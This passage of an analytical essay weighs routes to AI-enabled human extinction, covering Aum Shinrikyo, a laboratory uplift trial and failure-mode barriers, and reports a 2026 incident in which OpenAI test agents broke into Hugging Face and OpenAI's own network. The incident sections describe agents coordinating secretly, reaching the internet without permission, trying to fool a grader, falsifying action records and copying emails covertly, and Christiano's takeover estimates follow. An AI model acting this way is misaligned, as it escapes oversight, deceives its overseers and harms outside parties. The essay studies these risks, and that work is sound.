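It would also be very hard to hide. Making 300 million tonnes over ten years would mean making 30 million tonnes a year. That would take large factories, raw materials and many workers, all of which foreign governments could notice. In RAND's scenario, the AI disguises the factories' purpose and stockpiles the gases before releasing them. An AI good at fraud and logistics could help with that, perhaps by dividing the work among companies that each knew only a small part of the plan.

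A government with a big chemical industry might not need AI at all, and RAND's team admitted that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental. The main deterrent is probably that the government's leaders would have nowhere to live either. A ruler might still build up a stockpile as a doomsday weapon to threaten other countries, without intending to use it. He could then release it out of spite when he was about to lose power, even if he had not spent his life wanting to exterminate humanity.

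### Aum Shinrikyo

Few organised groups have come as close as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo to wanting the end of the world and having the means to attempt it. Nielsen writes that it began in 1987 and had recruited more than 10,000 people by the mid-1990s. Many were educated and in their twenties and thirties, and some knew a good deal about science and technology. The cult was rich enough to buy a sheep station in Australia, where it looked for uranium.

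At first, its leaders only predicted the apocalypse. They expected a nuclear war between the United States and Japan to begin in 1997 and destroy most of humanity. After they failed to win political power in 1990, they began trying to cause the catastrophe themselves. They worked on missiles and chemical and biological weapons. The historian Charles Townshend, whom Nielsen quotes, says police later found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people.

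The cult's attacks, including the one on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed dozens of people and affected thousands. That was terrible, but very far from an apocalypse. Its failure had several causes:

- Making a weapon took practical skill as well as scientific knowledge. The cult's biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone.
- Secrecy limited how many people could help. Most members knew nothing about the attacks, and those who did could hardly ask outside specialists for advice.
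- The police were closing in. The cult carried out the subway attack in a hurry because its leaders expected a raid, and the authorities arrested them afterwards.
- Its most successful weapon could not spread by itself. Sarin harms the people it reaches, but they don't pass it on like an infection.

The figure of four million is also misleading, because reaching it would require delivering a deadly dose to each victim. Even if the cult had done this, it would have killed less than 0.1% of the people alive at the time.

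Aum's beliefs also limited its aims. Its members expected to be an elect who survived the apocalypse, so its leaders wanted most people dead, but not everyone. Nielsen says some other apocalyptic groups have planned to die along with everyone else, which is closer to aiming for extinction. But he says such groups often involve serious mental illness and are usually not very competent.

AI might matter most by giving skills to people who want to destroy humanity but don't know how. Suppose that one person in a million would destroy humanity if they could, which would be about 8,200 people today. If 100,000 people had the necessary skills, and the skills were equally common among would-be destroyers and everyone else, an average of 0.1 people would have both the wish and the skills. If AI gave the skills to ten million people, the average would be ten. These numbers are invented, and skill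 alone wouldn't give anybody materials, a laboratory or a way to reach the whole world. But AI could increase the danger in this way even if it made no one more violent.

### What AI adds in a laboratory

The best language models already do better than experts on some written test questions about laboratory procedures and troubleshooting, but that doesn't show that a beginner using one can do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices, randomly assigned to work with or without access to AI, carried out biology tasks in a real laboratory. Independent judges assessed the results. Earlier studies of this kind had involved ten people at most or lasted only a short time.

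Only 5.2% of the novices with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. If the groups were about equal in size, that was four people with AI and five without. AI gave no detectable help with completing the whole sequence.

The result is reassuring, but the numbers are small. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rate runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so AI could still have nearly doubled the success rate. The trial also tested only complete beginners. Aum's scientists would have understood more of the advice and might have known which parts to doubt. But the novices had the advantages of working in a real laboratory and not having to hide from the police.

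The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. The same trial might produce different results today.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that "uplift", the extra ability AI gives someone, can be measured only against a clear comparison, and depends on the user, the task and the model. A model might be nearly useless to a beginner but valuable to a trained team stuck on one problem. If so, AI would help a future group like Aum more than it helped the novices in the trial. A trial with trained scientists and current models would help test this.

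### Whether control could come before killing

The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection to RAND is that an AI would not need to kill everyone at once. It could take control of humanity first and cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time. The Observatory gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after a German air raid on Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's nine million people.

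This is a serious gap in RAND's study. If an attacker already controls the food supply, the police and the news, people who isolate themselves are no longer much of an obstacle. The attacker could also order some people to kill others, or have them make a weapon under a false pretext. The permanent dictatorship discussed earlier could therefore be a step towards extinction if its rulers, or the AI that served them, ever set out to cause it.

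But the Dutch surrendered because they expected most people to survive. People who knew that the victor planned to kill everybody would have no reason to surrender, so the attacker would have to hide the plan. The occupation also ended after five years, because foreign armies defeated Germany. An attacker with billions of years to spare would need control that no outside power could end, and the Observatory's example doesn't show how anyone would get it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control.

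The Observatory also objects that RAND's team examined only three methods, although a superintelligence might think of others. That is true, and nobody can rule out other methods. However, one commenter pointed out that the critics didn't offer an example. Without one, the objection makes RAND's conclusion less certain but doesn't show that extinction is likely.

### The barriers in a failure-mode analysis

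In a preprint dated October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki also avoid estimating the chance of extinction. They use failure-mode analysis, which here means tracing how a disaster might unfold and asking which barriers could stop it. Their work covers more than RAND's because it includes harm from misaligned AI, misuse, careless organisations and competition, as well as permanent outcomes other than extinction.

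They list six barriers in one possible path to disaster:

1. The AI does what its designers intended.
2. Tests reveal what it can do and how it behaves.
3. Technical restrictions contain it.
4. Laws and institutions prevent dangerous use.
5. People intervene once something goes wrong.
6. Enough people and knowledge survive for humanity to recover.

Misuse bypasses the first barrier, since the AI may be doing what a harmful user asked. Suppose each of the six barriers has a 20% chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that all six fail is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000. Without the first barrier, it rises to 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. The real barriers wouldn't be independent, though. A pandemic that disabled governments could weaken both intervention and recovery.

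Sienicki and Sienicki put the point about recovery in a formula. If *p* is the chance of an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of civilization, and *Q* is the chance of then avoiding every permanent outcome, the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route is

*p*(1 − *Q*).

With an invented *p* of 10%, the result is 0.1% if *Q* is 99% but 5% if *Q* is 50%. RAND's arguments about scattered populations are relevant to one part of *Q*, the chance that some people survive, but provide little evidence about whether the survivors could rebuild. The formula also leaves out routes without a sudden disaster, such as gradual disempowerment, which would have to be added separately.

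The two studies seem to disagree about intent. Vermeer says that none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident, whereas Sienicki and Sienicki argue that AI could cause a catastrophe without being hostile or intending to harm people. But they are writing about catastrophe in general, and they also say that extinction needs a separate argument. An AI that destroyed humanity's food supply while pursuing another goal could fit both accounts only if "intent" included knowingly accepting everyone's death as a side effect. RAND's team didn't examine that case, although it is close to the one Yudkowsky and Soares fear most.

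Vermeer opposes halting AI development to avoid such an uncertain risk, because people care a great deal about its benefits. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics and research on AI safety. The first three would help against a human or AI attacker, and would be worthwhile even if AI never became capable of such attacks.

### The six questions

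Someone who tries to cause human extinction could be a cult leader, a ruler with nothing left to lose, or a person who has obtained a state's weapons. An AI could also try by itself. Very few people want everyone to die, and many who want an apocalypse expect to survive it. People with the means, such as an army or a chemical industry, seldom have the motive because most of them want to keep ruling.

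AI might give a small group scientific advice and help it organise. It might also help the group stay secret, because the group could do more with fewer members. A state already has scientists and factories, so AI might mainly replace the people who would refuse to help once they understood the plan. The laboratory trial gives some reassurance about beginners, but it didn't test skilled groups or current models.

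The attack would have to get past restrictions on the AI, controls on materials, intelligence agencies, and the doubts of everyone who helped. People's efforts to isolate themselves, find treatments and rebuild would also have to fail. With nuclear weapons or an ordinary infectious disease, the attacker would probably have to keep hunting survivors after civilization had collapsed. Potent greenhouse gases or mirror bacteria could kill the remaining survivors without further action by the attacker, which would make the result worldwide and permanent.

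Sienicki and Sienicki argue that AI doesn't have to surpass people at everything to be dangerous, but they don't claim that moderately capable AI could cause an existential catastrophe. An assistant good at one kind of science might help a capable group cause a pandemic. To make sure no one survived, the group would probably need AI that could run machines without human maintenance, or a weapon that nobody has built yet.

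Human intent alone would therefore not be enough to cause extinction. Aum Shinrikyo's leaders wanted to kill most people, not everyone, and they fell far short even with money and scientists. Intent would become far more dangerous if AI could supply the missing skills and a weapon existed that needed no further help after its release.

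## The Hugging Face break-in: harm that no person intended

Hardly anyone wants to cause human extinction, but AI can also do harm that nobody intended. An AI agent is a model that can take a series of actions by itself, such as writing and running programs. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to do this, so the incident is a good test of the claim that human misuse is the only danger from AI.

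### What OpenAI asked for and what the agents did

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack so that it could choose safeguards before releasing models. Its test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to obtain hidden data, which proves it succeeded. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

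Many of the tasks were impossible. The test's developers estimate that the intended flaw gives no way into 30–40% of the programs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other, so the agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700. Agents with a task they could do presumably had little reason to ask for help.

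The stuck agents found ways to communicate and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied some private data. They then turned to OpenAI's own network and had full control of a group of its research computers by 19 July, when OpenAI noticed suspicious activity. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

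OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

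Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents broke in mainly to find out how the test was scored, and less to steal answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task. But they expected a grader to read the record of their work and reject data obtained in the wrong way, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool the grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the data they already had.

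The investigators inferred these motives from the reasoning that the models write out before they act, so "wanted" here describes that text and the behaviour that followed. It doesn't imply that the agents felt anything. The investigators had to rely on AI to read the records, because there were more than a thousand and most were extremely long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

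### Missed warnings and missing safeguards

On one reading, people caused the break-in by running powerful agents with poor safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. Agents began leaving each other messages in May, and late that month an OpenAI team saw an agent doing this and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were again communicating, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, made repairs and resumed testing two days later. Competition with other AI companies may help explain the quick restart.

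The agents also ran without protections that OpenAI gives its customers. In later tests, models could be over 100 times less likely to break into computer systems when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If 10% of unprotected agents would try to break into something and the protections cut that to 0.1%, 20 agents out of 20,000 would still try. In July, discoveries by single agents quickly spread to hundreds of others.

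OpenAI had also unintentionally trained its models to behave this way. Some models got high scores in training by cheating in ways that nobody noticed, and this cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

### An aim that nobody gave the agents

On the other reading, the agents pursued an aim of their own, which is the pattern people fear in an AI takeover. The agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw. Nobody asked them to fool a grader or gain control of other computers, but both seemed useful for passing the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). This fits instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for many goals.

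Many agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but carried on because it might help solve the task. One decided not to harm real systems, but reversed that decision after another agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

Wijk and colleagues also found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Some learned to falsify the record of their actions. About 7% of the records contained falsified steps, though the ones the investigators found were all small tests. In the cases they saw, the agents wrote about fooling the automatic grader, not people.

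Both readings can be true. Better safeguards would probably have greatly reduced the harm, but even with the same poor safeguards, agents that stopped and reported an impossible task would have done none. Poor safeguards explain why nobody stopped the agents sooner, but not why the agents were doing harm. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also look for a middle ground between security specialists and the AI safety researchers who have mostly treated such incidents as a crisis for alignment.

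### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano gave three lectures on AI takeover in Toronto in November 2026. He sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation but was speaking for himself. In a takeover as he describes it, even a president could no more stop the AI systems than an ordinary person could stop the US military.

His argument starts with training, where developers reward models for high scores and so produce models that seek them, sometimes by cheating. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. The blogger thezvi writes that if a task is hard enough, an AI's best option may be to take over whatever assigns the score, and it may then need more power to stop people from taking that control back.

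According to the summary published with Christiano's lectures, the July incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. But the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

Christiano's estimates depend on different conditions. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, gives the estimate for superintelligence, and thezvi quotes the estimate for losing control over the next year.

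| What might happen | Christiano's estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence within a year | About 1 in 3 | Development doesn't slow down |
| Humans lose control of AI within a year | Closer to 10% than to 1% | Significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them down |
| AI takeover within three years | "High", with no number | Holds even with realistic policies |
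| AI takeover, with no date given | About 1 in 2 | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can |

These figures are roughly consistent. If superintelligence has a 1 in 3 chance of arriving within a year, and a 50% chance of then leading to a takeover, the risk is about 17%. But one person's guesses can be consistent and still be wrong, and Christiano says nobody has a model that could produce a reliable number.

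Whether incidents like this pose an existential threat depends largely on whether one with a far more capable model could grow until people couldn't recover from it. Thezvi thinks many people doubt this, because the AI might stop once it got its score or people might notice in time. The July incident gives some support to each side. One leading agent seems to have abandoned Hugging Face after finding nothing there that would help it cheat, although its run may just have ended. But other agents took control of OpenAI's computers after Hugging Face had locked them out.

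### Whether software needs a will of its own

Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They have spent much of their careers on environmental risks and claim no expertise in AI. They blame the break-in on tactics that the models learned in training, impossible tasks, a nearly unlimited computing budget, a badly secured test environment and disabled safeguards. They say software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware" to do terrible damage, and worry that fear of AI with its own aims distracts people from how governments and criminals could misuse it.

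The point about software is right, but it doesn't show that human misuse is the main danger. If software can do damage without a will of its own, it can do so whether a criminal is directing it or nobody is. Christiano's argument requires software that keeps working towards a result and finds routes its developers didn't expect, as the July agents did, but it doesn't require the software to be conscious or have free will.

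The writers also call misalignment an incoherent idea, because people use the word both for a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and for one that breaks the rules of a test. Most people would call the first case misuse. People often disagree about what AI should do, as Anthropic and the Department of War did, but neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face wanted the agents to break in.

The essay makes a better point when it says there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. It compares these tests to test flights, which push a prototype aircraft until something fails. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents don't refute this, because they ran without their usual safeguards. But a test shouldn't harm outsiders, and people lose the protection of safeguards whenever a company switches them off.

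### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The tests were misconfigured, so human error may explain more of these breaches than it does in OpenAI's case. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that OpenAI's agents had also attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious software to it.

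In November, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, but it isn't sure.

These incidents suggest that the problem isn't limited to one company or model. They don't show how often agents behave this way, because companies run many tests and the public hears mainly about the failures.

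### Responsibility without intent

OpenAI calls the models' actions unintended, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. If they are right, AI can harm others without anyone intending it, so misuse is not the only danger. The incident is too small to show whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe without misuse.

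People can be responsible for harm they didn't intend. OpenAI's staff chose the training, the tasks and the safeguards, and they decided to resume testing. Laws against hacking usually apply to people who meant to break in, but negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it, and The Record expected the case to raise questions about liability. A company that made the same mistakes after July would have a weaker excuse, because it would know what such agents can do.

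The incident could also make misuse easier to imagine. OpenAI warns that as these abilities spread, other people may deliberately use similar agents for attacks.

### How far this was from an existential catastrophe

Before the lectures, Christiano called the damage from this and similar incidents "very small-scale", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. He thought much more powerful systems might do irreversible harm. Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) points out that no model tried to exterminate people.

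The agents lacked most of what a takeover would require. They ran on OpenAI's computers. The attack faded after a large share of them stopped at the same time on 12 July, and investigators couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Of RAND's four requirements for causing extinction, the agents partly met one, because they had some ability to hide what they were doing. They had no aim of killing anyone, no control of weapons or factories, and no way to keep running without people.

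The slow response is more worrying. The agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI didn't connect them with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public. More capable agents could do far more in nine days. Christiano said in his second lecture that future AI could manipulate people, create new weapons and take over robots, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Hindustan Times reported a talk in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that agents could easily escape control in financial markets too. Such an escape might hurt millions of people, but humanity could recover from it.

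### The six questions

When no person intends the harm, the AI systems that people built and set to work cause it themselves. They don't have to want to hurt anyone, and may only have a goal that people's rules get in the way of. In these cases AI supplies both the motive and the skill, whereas a person who misuses AI already has a motive.

The threat of prison or retaliation may deter a plotter or a government, but there is little reason to expect it to deter software that is trying to pass a test. Few people want everyone dead, but that is no protection against an AI that might kill everyone as a side effect. Protection against such an AI depends more on training, monitoring and the ability to switch it off. Other agents might refuse to help it, but too few did in July to stop the attack.

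Unintended harm would become worldwide and permanent in much the same ways as harm from misuse, through control that nobody could end or a weapon that left no survivors.

An AI with no person on its side would probably need a larger advantage in intelligence over humans, though, because it would start without a president's army or a company's money and people would be trying to stop it.
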